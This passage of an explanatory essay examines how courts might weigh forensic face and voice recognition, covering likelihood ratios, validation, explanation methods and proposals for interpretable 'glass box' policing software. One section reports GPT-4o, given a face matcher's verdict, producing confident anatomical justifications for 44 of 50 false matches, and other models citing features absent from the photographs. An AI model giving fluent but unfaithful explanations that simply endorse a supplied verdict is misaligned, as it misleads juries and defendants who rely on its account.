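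Suppose the defendant's score is 0.82. In the laboratory's tests, 20 per cent of same-person pairs score between 0.81 and 0.83, as do 0.02 per cent of different-person pairs. These are invented figures, but they give

likelihood ratio = 0.20 ÷ 0.0002 = 1,000

The score is a thousand times more probable if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. It does not follow that the defendant is a thousand times more likely to be guilty than innocent. That depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds that he was the robber before anyone considered the score:

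posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If the robber could be any one of ten million people, the prior odds for each are about one in ten million. The posterior odds are then 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or one in ten thousand, so the defendant is still almost certainly innocent. A headcount gives the same answer, since about 2,000 of ten million strangers (0.02 per cent) would score in the same narrow range.

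This calculation assumes that the robber is among the ten million, that each of them is equally likely to be him, and that there is no other evidence. If the robber used a key that only about a hundred people had, the prior odds would be roughly one in a hundred, and the same score would give posterior odds of ten to one in favour of guilt. The prior odds must also exclude the search result. If detectives suspect a man only because the software listed him, counting their suspicion as separate evidence would use the same resemblance twice.

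The ratio of 1,000 applies only to photographs similar to those used to calculate it. King explains that as resolution falls, the scores of same-person pairs drop towards those of different-person pairs. For faces as small as the one in the Williams still, perhaps 5 per cent of same-person pairs and 0.5 per cent of different-person pairs would score near 0.82. The ratio would then be 10, so an expert who reported 1,000 after calibrating the software on mugshots would have overstated the evidence a hundredfold.

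The people in the calibration data also matter. If most of them are white men, the ratio could badly overstate the evidence against a Black woman. The different-person pairs should also reflect who else could plausibly be in the footage. If it plainly shows a young man, comparing the defendant with elderly women would make his score look more unusual than it is.

Forensic scientists can test the ratios themselves. One common measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where LR is the ratio that the system gives to each pair:

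cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-person pairs]

A system that gives every pair a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1, and a perfect system has a cost near zero. Confident mistakes raise the cost sharply. Before division by the number of pairs, a ratio of 1,000 adds about 0.001 to the first average if the pair comes from the same person, but about 10 to the second if it comes from two different people. A vendor that exaggerates its ratios therefore does badly on this test even if its system ranks candidates well.

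### The case for relying on validation

Some forensic scientists think a court needs little more than good tests of this kind. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic data scientist at Aston University in England, wants laboratories to use transparent and reproducible methods that resist human bias, to report likelihood ratios, and to calibrate and validate their systems under casework conditions. An embedding system can meet these requirements even if nobody can name what any of its numbers represents. A sealed commercial product would have trouble meeting the transparency requirement, but mainly because of the vendor's secrecy.

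The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) took a similar view of human examiners in its 2016 report on forensic science. Nobody can directly observe how an examiner reaches a judgement, so PCAST relied on studies that gave examiners pairs of samples with known answers and counted their errors. It held that experience and professional judgement could not replace such studies. For fingerprints, it concluded that the rate of false identifications could be as high as one in 306 cases based on one study and one in 18 based on another.

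Jurors could not have worked out those rates by looking at minutiae. Readable features did not prevent the error in Brandon Mayfield's case, though they made it easier to explain afterwards. A well-tested system that gives no reasons would often be a safer choice for a court than an untested examiner who can explain a conclusion.

### Whether this match is one of the errors

A defendant cannot tell from a low average error rate whether his own case is one of the errors, and he has no named feature that he can show to be wrong.

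Twins are an extreme example. Grother and colleagues found that a search for one twin will very often return the other with a high score, even at strict thresholds. For an innocent man whose identical twin committed the robbery, the average rate among strangers is almost irrelevant. The British test included one pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other fell within the range for photographs of the same person. The laboratory left those comparisons out of its false alarm rates, which was reasonable for a population average but would be misleading in a case where the defendant has a twin.

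Most lookalikes are harder to recognise as a special case. The defendant may share a hairline, a jaw and a style of glasses with the robber, and no standard demographic category covers that combination. Investigators could eventually name the five false points in the case against Mayfield, but even an exact error rate for the software would not show where it went wrong with the defendant.

Morrison's emphasis on casework conditions suggests a reply, which is to make the tests more like the case. Testers could use the same software version, degrade their images to 17 pixels between the eyes, put caps on the volunteers and choose strangers who resemble the defendant. They could also film the defendant with the shop's camera. If those images scored far higher against his mugshot than the robber's still did, that would be some evidence that he was not the man in the still.

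Such tests narrow the gap, but each added condition leaves fewer suitable people. The British audit had 60 Black women, and dividing them into four age groups would leave about 15 in each. As a rule of thumb, if testers see no errors in a set of independent comparisons, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is no higher than three divided by the number of comparisons. After 300 comparisons without an error, the true rate could still be 1 per cent.

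A police force could still run a useful test. If the laboratory had filmed its 401 volunteers with a shop's ceiling camera and compared each still with everyone else's mugshot, it would have made 401 × 400 = 160,400 comparisons between different people. No false matches among them would suggest a rate below about one in 50,000, though the real uncertainty would be greater because each person appears in hundreds of comparisons. That would be enough to test a claim about a single suspect whom police already had other reasons to investigate, but far too few comparisons to support a search of 19 million photographs, where a rate of one in 50,000 would still produce 380 false candidates.

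## Can explanation methods restore reasons for a match?

A defendant cannot learn from an error rate why the software gave his photograph a high score. Researchers have tried to supply that reason with heat maps, attributes read from the embedding, written explanations from language models, and networks that compute a score by adding up small comparisons. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the system's output. It can be plausible without being faithful, because a convincing description of two faces may have nothing to do with the score.

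Suppose an expert in the shop robbery case testifies that the software matched the defendant because of his eyes and eyebrows. A court could ask four questions before letting the jury hear this:

1. Does the explanation describe what caused the score?
2. Does it change when the cause changes?
3. Does the method give the same answer when somebody repeats it?
4. Could the defence show that the explanation is wrong?

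Terry Green's fingerprint chart passes the last test, because investigators could check each of his points against Ouhnane Daoud's finger.

### Finding the pixels that move a score

A heat map colours the parts of a photograph that most affect the similarity score. One way to make it is to cover parts of the face and recompute the score. CorrRISE, a 2024 method, typically uses 500 random masks of ten black squares each. If the score tends to fall when a square covers the nose, the map highlights the nose.

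Grad-CAM, an older method, takes a coarse grid of values from deep inside the network and stretches it over the photograph. This assumes that each cell of the grid depends only on the pixels beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) found that the assumption fails in deeper face networks, where cells at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face. A Grad-CAM map may therefore highlight the forehead when the network was responding to the nose.

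Their own method, FAME, works on the pixels directly:

1. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel of the probe would affect the score.
2. It changes the pixels very slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
3. It repeats this 500 times, keeping the other person's embedding fixed.
4. It subtracts the original image from the altered one, blurs the differences, and highlights the areas that changed most.

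Zhang and Günther adapted FAME from a technique for fooling neural networks. FAME finds the places where small changes most easily lower a score, which may not be the places that made the score high.

### The deletion test

Researchers check a heat map by removing regions of the face in the order the map ranks them. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. In the invented example below, two photographs have a similarity score of 0.60. Map A ranks the eyes first, then the nose, mouth and chin, and Map B reverses that order.

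| Regions removed | Score using Map A | Score using Map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Map A has the lower average, so it better describes what the score depended on. An insertion test instead adds regions to a blank image, and a good map makes the score rise quickly.

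Zhang and Günther ran both tests on many pairs, but instead of the score they measured how often the network still made the right decision. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. When the network compared frontal photographs with profiles, FAME averaged 55.8 per cent for deletion and 96.2 per cent for insertion. CorrRISE was almost as good, at 56.3 and 96.1 per cent, while Grad-CAM was worse, at 74.9 and 85.2 per cent.

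The results were much weaker for distant surveillance cameras, which are closer to the robbery case. FAME's insertion average fell to 60.2 per cent, and CorrRISE did slightly better than FAME on deletion. The network was probably less accurate on these images, so the maps may not be the cause of the low figure. Even so, an expert shouldn't cite the 96 per cent result to support a map made from a ceiling-camera still.

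These are tests of faithfulness, but they have weaknesses. A black square adds sharp edges that the network may react to, and blurring may leave enough detail for it to recognise the face. Comparing the map with a random ordering of pixels helps to show how much of the result comes from the map. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for xSSAB, a heat-map method. xSSAB clearly beat random order on deletion, averaging 0.481 against 0.658, but was practically no better on insertion, at 0.660 against 0.658.

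A stricter test changes one feature so that researchers know the right answer in advance. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) digitally replaced a feature such as the nose or mouth to create an artificial stranger. They built 3,648 sets of three images from photographs of 95 people. Each set contains a probe, another photograph of the same person and an altered version. A map passes if it highlights the part of the probe that matches the real person but not the altered one. This is close to what a defendant wants to know, namely why the software matched him rather than somebody similar.

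Even a faithful map shows only which areas of the image affected the match. If it highlights the nose, the cause might be the nose's shape, a shadow or a scar, so an expert who tells the jury that the men have "the same nose" is adding an interpretation. The map also changes with its settings. Zhang and Günther found that light blurring left scattered spots around the nose and mouth, while heavy blurring highlighted almost the whole face. The defence should therefore ask for the settings and try others.

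### Searching an embedding with words

Attribute read-outs use words instead of locations. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) connects face networks to models such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. In that space, a photograph of a bearded man lies near the words "a man with a beard".

Researchers passed the same photographs through a face network and CLIP, then calculated the linear map that best converted the face embeddings into CLIP's. A user could then type "a person wearing eyeglasses" and rank a gallery of converted face embeddings by how well they fitted the description.

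The researchers measured the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every face that fits the description ranks above every face that does not. On 22 descriptions of celebrities, the best converted embeddings scored 0.542 with CLIP, close to the 0.555 that CLIP scored with the photographs. A random conversion scored 0.202, so the embeddings did contain the information.

The conversion can fail on unfamiliar photographs. When Rubab and colleagues fitted it on one collection and tested it on another, the score for one ArcFace network fell from 0.734 to 0.365, not far above the 0.279 for a random conversion. Results were better for other networks, but an expert who fitted the conversion on celebrity portraits would need to test it again on shop-camera stills.

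More importantly, the experiment shows what an embedding contains but doesn't show what produced a match. Even if the read-out correctly finds glasses in both photographs, the glasses may have contributed a lot to the score or almost nothing.

An expert could test this by removing the direction associated with glasses from both embeddings and recomputing the score. A fall from 0.60 to 0.35 would suggest that information linked to glasses had contributed to the match. But older people wear glasses more often, so the same direction might also carry information about age. Rubab and colleagues did not run this test on match scores.

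Researchers also converted face embeddings into pictures. On seven attributes, such as beards and baldness, the pictures matched the original photographs 76 to 83 per cent of the time. But face networks gave the pictures similarity scores of only about 0.04 to 0.16 with the originals, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of the same person. If a prosecutor showed a jury such a picture as "what the software saw", the jury would see a face with the right beard and age that was not recognisable as the person in the original photograph.

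### A fluent explanation of a false match

Vision-language models accept images and produce text, so they can give the kind of reasons jurors expect. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to explain the decisions of AdaFace, a face recognition network.

The study used 200 pairs of photographs, with 50 false matches, 50 missed matches and 100 correct decisions. GPT-4o received each pair with three different prompts. The first gave AdaFace's score and verdict and asked why the verdict was right. The second gave the score, said it came from a face recognition model, without naming the model, and asked for an explanation. The third, a neutral prompt, asked only whether the photographs showed the same person.

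| Information in the prompt | False matches corrected | Missed matches corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace's score and verdict | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Score from an unnamed model | 12 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Neither | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-4o agreed with all 100 of AdaFace's correct decisions under every prompt. But when prompted to justify a false match, it did so in 44 of 50 cases.

When a prompt asked GPT-4o to justify one false match, it cited the alignment of the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. With the neutral prompt, it cited differences in eye spacing and nose width, among other features, and concluded that the photographs showed two different people. The photographs and AdaFace's score had not changed. A juror who read only the first reply would have received a confident anatomical explanation for a false match.

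The experiment has several limitations. One of the prompts that mentioned a score also named AdaFace and stated a verdict, so the results don't show which addition mattered more. The photographs came from a well-known public collection that may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Some of AdaFace's errors were easy to spot because its face detector had cropped the wrong person.

The bigger problem is that the researchers measured how often GPT-4o reached the right answer about identity, which does not test whether it correctly explained AdaFace. GPT-4o never received AdaFace's embeddings. When it corrected a false match by pointing out different jawlines, it gave a good reason to doubt the match, but different jawlines can't be why AdaFace scored the pair highly. In effect, GPT-4o made its own comparison of the photographs. A newer model might compare them more accurately, but if it received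 only the photographs and the score, it still wouldn't be able to show how AdaFace reached that score.

GPT-4o did worse on harder photographs. Sony and colleagues tested 2,000 pairs of different people whom AdaFace had scored as very similar. GPT-4o correctly recognised 68 per cent of the pairs as different people, and Grok-4, a model from xAI, recognised 26 per cent. Both beat AdaFace, which got none right, but the researchers had selected these pairs because AdaFace did badly on them.

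Training a model specifically to explain face comparisons does not guarantee faithful explanations either. *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model, described both faces as heart-shaped, while the paper's specialised model called one round. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model generated the descriptions used to train VerLM, and that VerLM's developers did not analyse how often it invented features.

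Estrada-Real and colleagues also asked vision-language models to do the matching themselves, so that the same model produced both the score and the explanation. In one case, the model Gemma gave photographs of two different people a score of 0.92 and described the mouth and the groove above it as "nearly identical". The researchers considered the explanation specific and grounded in the photographs, although the match was wrong. They judged the explanations by reading them, because there is no reference for which features a model should cite.

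Letting Gemma do the matching could also mean missing more true matches. At a threshold that would falsely match one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, Gemma missed 21 per cent of same-person pairs, compared with 6 per cent for AdaFace.

Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, found that models often cited facial features that nobody could verify, or that were not in the photographs, even when they made the right decision. They also found that adding a face matcher's score to the prompt improved the decisions but did not consistently produce faithful explanations.

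Written explanations are still useful for raising questions. If a model's explanation suggests that the software compared the wrong person in a crowded image, an expert can check the crop. The expert could then use the crop as evidence instead of relying on the explanation.

### A score made from patches

Ozturk and colleagues instead built a network, RRFNet, whose score divides into local comparisons. RRFNet cuts each face into patches before analysing them, so the numbers for a patch can depend only on the pixels inside it. In an ordinary network, a value labelled "nose" may also depend on the chin.

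One version uses 33 overlapping patches, each 28 pixels wide, from an image 112 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a vector of 512 numbers and averages the vectors to produce an embedding for the whole face. It then compares two faces by cosine similarity, as usual.

The average makes it possible to divide up the score. Suppose each face has only two patches, with embeddings e for the eyes and m for the mouth. Apart from a constant, multiplying the two averages gives

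(e₁ + m₁)·(e₂ + m₂) = e₁·e₂ + e₁·m₂ + m₁·e₂ + m₁·m₂

Dividing by the lengths of the two sums turns this into a cosine. If the four terms then contribute 0.45, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.12, the score is 0.60, and three-quarters of it comes from comparing the eyes in one image with the eyes in the other. With 33 patches per image, there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms.

Rotating the embeddings changes the contributions of single coordinates but not those of patch comparisons. An expert can therefore calculate exactly how much each patch comparison contributed, without a separate heat-map method.

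The approach had little or no accuracy cost in the paper's own tests, which averaged results over seven collections of paired photographs.

| Network | Patches per face | Average accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Whole face | 95.09% | 17 hours |
| RRFNet, 28-pixel patches | 33 | 95.07% | 81 hours |
| RRFNet, 56-pixel patches | 5 | 95.46% | 49 hours |

Hiding some patches during training raised the best result to 95.69 per cent. The main drawback was computing time, as the small-patch version took almost five times as long to train as ArcFace and more than twice as long to compare two photographs. The larger patches were more accurate but gave a less precise explanation, because each covered a quarter of the image.

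These results concern pairs of photographs, so they don't show how well the network would search a large gallery.

RRFNet also passed the deletion test. Its average score with small patches was 0.199, compared with 0.282 for the best heat-map method applied to ArcFace, although some of the difference may come from the networks themselves. When the researchers blurred the most influential regions, usually around the nose and eyes, in photographs of different people, the similarity scores dropped sharply, so the contributions were informative about false matches too.

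The explanation is still harder to read than a fingerprint chart. RRFNet compares every patch of one photograph with every patch of the other, so part of a score may come from an eyebrow in one resembling a cheek in the other. In photographs of the same person, a patch's closest match was in the same position only 20 to 50 per cent of the time, though many of the other matches may have been overlapping neighbours. A simpler design that compared only patches in the same position averaged 93.12 per cent, about two points lower than RRFNet.

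Each patch still has 512 unnamed numbers. The defence could prove that the eye region contributed most of the score, but RRFNet would not show whether the cause was the men's eyes or their similar glasses. To find out, an expert would have to edit the glasses and run the comparison again.

### Voice attributes with likelihood ratios

BA-LR, a method for comparing voices, goes further by giving each learned attribute its own likelihood ratio. Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024), in *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, trained a network to represent a recording as a list of attributes, each present or absent, and kept 205 of them.

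For each attribute, the software estimates how common it is among speakers, how often a recording fails to show it, and how often noise makes it appear falsely. Sharing a rare attribute is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. If the software never made detection errors, an attribute found in one speaker in ten would give a likelihood ratio of 10 when both recordings had it. The software multiplies the ratios for all the attributes, much as a DNA program does with loci.

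Suppose three attributes give ratios of 10, 2 and 0.2. The combined ratio is 10 × 2 × 0.2 = 4, which favours the prosecution. If the defence shows that background noise produced the first attribute, the ratio falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which favours the defendant. The challenge to point E in the fingerprint example worked similarly.

Ben-Amor and colleagues tested BA-LR on Dutch recordings of 302 men, including calls made through a real police interception system. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common, was about 1 per cent for headset recordings but 10 to 13 per cent for intercepted calls. A conventional embedding system had error rates of 8 to 11 per cent on those calls. The comparison is rough because BA-LR's figures came from the best of 15 random splits of the data.

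The multiplied ratios were badly exaggerated. BA-LR scored about 9 to 10 on intercepted calls on the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where lower is better and a system that reports a ratio of 1 for every pair scores 1. A jury would therefore have been better off without BA-LR's ratios. One likely reason for the exaggeration is that multiplication treats the attributes as independent. Another is that the software was trained on recordings unlike police intercepts.

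Calibration on similar Dutch recordings reduced the cost to between 0.38 and 0.45. Giving the attributes different weights, and dropping some, reduced it to about 0.3 and the equal error rate to between 7 and 8 per cent. Readable steps in a calculation therefore do not make its result reliable. Ben-Amor and colleagues themselves called for more research before anyone used the method in real cases.

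The attributes also lack agreed meanings, because the network finds them automatically. Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues (2023), in *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, tried to describe them in phonetic terms. Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025), in *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, still considered the attributes' interpretation "unclear". A defence expert could recompute the ratio without attribute 137, but might not know what to listen for in the recording.

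### Applying the standard in court

The table applies the four questions to the methods.

| Method | Describes the cause? | Changes with the cause? | Repeatable? | Can the defence refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME heat map | Partly: a location, not a feature | Usually, in tests on many pairs | Yes, with the same settings | Yes, by covering the region and rescoring |
| Attribute read-out | Not shown | Not tested | Yes, with the same conversion | The attribute, but not easily its role in the score |
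| Written explanation from photographs and a score | No | Not reliably | Changes with the prompt | The description, but not the claimed cause |
| RRFNet | Yes, by patch | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing a patch and rescoring |
| BA-LR | Yes, by attribute | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the attributes lack clear meanings |

CorrRISE would do slightly worse than FAME on repeatability, because its random masks can produce a different map each time.

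Under this standard, a court would exclude GPT-4o's account of AdaFace as an explanation of the score, even if it sounded sensible. The court could admit a heat map, but only to show that a region affected the score, and only if the expert had tested that map on the photographs in the case. Good average results would not be enough, because the map might be wrong for this pair.

RRFNet could also help explain why the defendant outranked the next candidate, which no witness to an embedding system's score was able to do. Suppose the defendant scored 0.60, with 0.45 from comparisons between eye patches and 0.15 from the rest of the face. The next candidate scored 0.55, with 0.30 from the eyes and 0.25 from the rest. The defendant ranked higher only because of the eye region, since the other man matched better on the rest of the face. If the robber and the defendant both wore glasses, the defence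 would have a specific reason to ask for another search without the eye patches.

RRFNet can explain a match only if the police used it for the original search. Running Robert Williams's photograph through it now would produce a new score with its own reasons, but would not explain why Rank One's algorithm ranked him ninth in 2019. *BA-LR*, a software library from the French research institute Inria, has the same limitation. It can derive voice attributes from another model's embeddings, but those attributes would explain the new likelihood ratio, not the score that the other model had already given.

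## Should high-stakes decisions require an interpretable model?

RRFNet can explain its own matches but not those made by other software. If the police use software that never computed a reason for its match, a court cannot order them to disclose one. Anyone who wants built-in explanations therefore has to require them before the police buy the software.

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both at Duke University, call for legislation requiring "glass box" AI for most police uses that could help to investigate or convict someone. In a glass box, a person can see which factors the model used in a particular case and how it combined them. Explanations added to a black box afterwards do not qualify, because they may misrepresent how the model reached its result.

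Their argument has three steps:

1. The people who make criminal decisions, and the people who face them, must be able to understand the grounds.
2. Interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes.
3. The state therefore has no good reason to prefer a black box, and must justify any exception.

### Why the grounds should be understandable

Garrett and Rudin base the right to understand on existing constitutional law, including *Brady* and the right to confront witnesses. A defendant can make little use of either if nobody can say what the software relied on. They add that Rule 702 requires an expert to have applied a method reliably in the case at hand, and a black box that works well on average may have failed in that case.

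A checklist used in New Mexico to estimate the risk that a person released before trial will commit a new crime is an example of an interpretable model. It has a scale of up to 13 points. A person gets two points for being 22 or younger, three if another charge was pending at the time of the offence, and one for a previous misdemeanour conviction, with further points for a more serious record. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction scores 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. If the defence lawyer shows that a court had already dismissed the pending charge, the score falls to 3. The lawyer can also challenge the checklist itself, for example because it ignores the current charge.

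Courts have not recognised a general right to this kind of transparency. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. It required only that judges receive written warnings about the score's limits. Garrett and Rudin reply that a warning doesn't help anyone check whether a particular score is right. They also point out that the defendant asked for the source code but not for information about how COMPAS was developed from its training data.

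One objection is that courts already rely on judgements nobody can fully explain. An eyewitness who recognises a face cannot say how her brain did it. A lawyer can ask her about the light and the distance, but can also ask similar questions about a probe image. So the right to understand cannot require a complete account of how every piece of evidence arose.

I think the case for a right to an explanation is strongest when the decision depends on the software's output. A judge can give full reasons for a conviction without knowing why the software ranked the defendant first if the police found the stolen cash in his flat, but not if the only other evidence is a line-up built around the software's candidate.

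Garrett and Rudin want their rule to cover investigations too. They argue that if the FBI paid millions of dollars to secret informants, judges would want to know whether the informants were reliable, even if none of them testified. This is a good argument for testing face recognition, but a weaker one for making it interpretable, because a judge can assess an informant's record without knowing how he gets his information.

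### Where the accuracy evidence comes from

Garrett and Rudin argue that a model people can understand need not be less accurate, contrary to what many lawyers and computer scientists assume. For predictions of reoffending, they have strong evidence. Rudin and other researchers found a rule, short enough for a judge to memorise, that predicts rearrest within two years about as well as COMPAS, which may use as many as 137 inputs. The rule predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three previous crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous crimes.

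These predictions use tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of convictions. Photographs are raw data. The 5,000th pixel may show a cheek in one photograph and a wall in another, so the software must first turn the pixels into something it can compare. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data. This is a large concession, because the rule would cover face recognition.

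Between 2013 and 2018, as developers of face recognition switched to deep networks, the best algorithm's failures to rank the correct person first in NIST's mugshot test fell about 18-fold. Each failure puts someone else at the top of the list, so returning to the older systems would hurt some innocent people as well as the police.

Garrett and Rudin also cite a theory of why simple models often do well. When chance heavily influences an outcome, many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Reoffending is such an outcome because it depends on events that have not happened yet. Whether two photographs show the same person is already settled, and the best algorithms judge nearly all good photographs correctly, so the theory gives little reason to expect that a simple face matcher would do as well. The theory might apply better to blurred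 stills, which leave more uncertainty, but the older systems did especially badly on poor images.

Garrett and Rudin reply that an interpretable model need not be simple. In a 2019 study, Chaofan Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, built a neural network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might identify a red-bellied woodpecker by its bright red cap. According to Garrett and Rudin, the network was as accurate as comparable black boxes, though the study found that some versions were up to about 3.5 percentage points less accurate.

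Classifying birds is easier than identifying faces because the network chooses from a fixed list of species, all included in its training data, and birdwatchers already have names for the marks that distinguish them. A police system must compare people who were not in its training data, and there is no comparable guide to the features that distinguish their faces. RRFNet is better evidence for their reply, since it performed about as well as ArcFace on pairs of face photographs, but its published tests did not include searches of a large gallery.

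Both networks are also harder to understand than the New Mexico checklist. They show which parts of two images they compared, but they compare those parts using learned numbers. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that networks for images have their own "specialized notion of interpretability". A law that accepted this weaker kind of interpretability would give a defendant a region of the face to dispute, but he still could not check the score by hand.

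### Errors that secrecy hid

Garrett and Rudin argue that black boxes perform worse in practice because criminal records are full of mistakes that a black box hides. They made the same claim about forensic software in a shorter article, *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023). Officials in Broward County, Florida, apparently spent years using a COMPAS score designed for parole to assess people awaiting trial. The FBI's statistics for DNA matches contained simple mathematical errors for more than 15 years, which outsiders could not find because the bureau had not published the figures.

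These serious failures came from secrecy and poor checking, not from numbers that nobody could interpret. An outsider who knew which COMPAS score the county was using could have spotted the mistake without understanding how COMPAS worked, and one who had the FBI's figures could have redone the calculations.

Garrett and Rudin distinguish transparency, which means sharing a model's formula, from interpretability, which means being able to understand its calculations. They also acknowledge that New York's DNA program, FST, was an ordinary program that officials had refused to disclose. But they use "black box" both for programs that are kept secret and for models that people can't understand even when disclosed, so harm caused by secrecy helps support their case against the second kind.

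Their account of face recognition has a similar weakness. It mainly describes software that measures distances between facial landmarks, much as the *Arteaga* court did, and mentions only in parentheses that a neural network may look for features that "cannot be easily described". This emphasis makes an interpretable replacement seem easier to build than it probably is.

There appears to be no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for reoffending scores, but it is still unclear how much accuracy an interpretable system would lose in face searches.

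### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is unsettled, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Garrett and Rudin put it on the government, which would have to show "something like a compelling state interest" before using a black box. They allow exceptions. A national security agency might keep a model secret if independent researchers had examined it. A new system that performed much better might also qualify, if the government could show why an interpretable model would not do. Explanations added afterwards would then be acceptable.

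Face recognition might meet this standard, but past progress alone doesn't show that it does. NIST's figures compare recent networks with products from 2013, whereas the government would have to compare its product with the best interpretable network available today. The fairest test would use the same kind of images and the same gallery size as real police searches. A government could commission one, as Britain's did for its police database.

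There are good reasons to put the burden on the government. It chooses the product and can pay for tests, while a defendant usually can't. Vendors also have little reason to develop interpretable systems as long as police departments keep buying uninterpretable ones. Garrett and Rudin argue that public money should not go to a black box unless someone has shown that it performs better.

A strict rule would amount to a ban until somebody built and tested a suitable product. Garrett and Rudin accept this, and call local decisions to stop using face recognition "an appropriate response absent a glass box system". Some robbers, and some more dangerous people, would stay free as a result. Detectives might also rely more on tips and eyewitnesses, which can lead to wrongful arrests too.

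### Test the system, or limit what a match can do

Another approach is to require good tests and access for the defence, but not an interpretable model. The forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison's proposals suggest this approach, as does PCAST's preference for measured error rates over an examiner's experience. Robin Feldman and colleagues defend a similar view of medical AI. In a passage that Garrett and Rudin quote, they write that "just because we can't completely understand something doesn't mean we shouldn't trust it".

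This approach would let the police keep their most accurate software. But a defendant could learn only how often the system goes wrong with people like him, not why it identified him. The approach also depends on judges insisting on both the tests and the access. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court found TrueAllele reliable even though its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies and the defence had not received the source code. A rule meant to replace explanations with independent tests could easily lead courts to trust the vendor instead.

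Another approach limits what the police may do with a match. The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, which the ACLU helped to bring, forbids Detroit police from arresting someone solely because of a face match, or based on a line-up that directly follows one. The police need other reliable evidence connecting the person to the crime. Groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center want to end police use of face recognition altogether.

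A limit on arrests can be applied without settling whether an embedding can be made interpretable, but it means the police must sometimes leave a correctly identified suspect alone because they have no other evidence against him. Its effect also depends on what counts as other evidence. Detroit's rule about line-ups is important because, if the only requirement had been that a match could not be the "sole basis" for an arrest, the guard's choice of Williams might have counted as corroboration, although the guard had reportedly not seen the theft.

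Such a limit also needs a duty to disclose the search. Otherwise an officer who isn't allowed to rely on a match has one more reason to hide the search by writing that he identified the suspect through "investigative means".

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that identifies unknown people from their faces as high-risk. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on building face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet.

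The Act's transparency duty falls first on the vendor, which must design the system so that its users, here the police, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known limits. The system must log the time of each search, the database used, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Such a log would have contained the answers to several of Francisco Arteaga's questions.

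The Act requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, though national lawmakers may exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. A second reviewer helps, but much less if the reviewers know each other's answers. Three FBI examiners agreed in misidentifying Brandon Mayfield. The Act also bars the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded footage.

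A person affected by such a decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to exceptions in EU or national law. Someone in Williams's position might learn that the software ranked him ninth, that an examiner chose him and that a guard picked him from a line-up. He might not learn why the software ranked him there, because the right concerns the decision and not the calculation behind the score.

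The Act's draft required that users be able to interpret the output, and Garrett and Rudin hoped regulators would read this as a duty to show the factors behind each result. The final wording is still loose enough for a vendor to argue that a score, a scale and a good manual are sufficient.

### Washington and Maryland

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal rules committees dropped, would have tested machine evidence for reliability, not interpretability. Several states have their own laws on police face recognition.

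Washington's facial recognition law is perhaps the farthest-reaching of those Garrett and Rudin reviewed. It requires agencies to tell defendants about a face search in good time before trial and to publish reports on the data their systems use. It does not require them to disclose anything that would make the search's score interpretable.

Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, comes closer to limiting how police and prosecutors can use a match. A match can help to establish probable cause only if independently obtained evidence supports it, and prosecutors cannot introduce the match at trial. They must tell the defendant that the police used face recognition, and name the system and the databases. Arteaga and Tybear Miles had to go to appeal courts to get an order to disclose this kind of information.

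Maryland's rule keeps the match out of the trial, which stops jurors from mistaking a score for a probability. But no prosecution expert then has to defend the software in front of a judge, so the rule partly preserves the gap that let face searches go untested.

### Demands that carry over to other decisions

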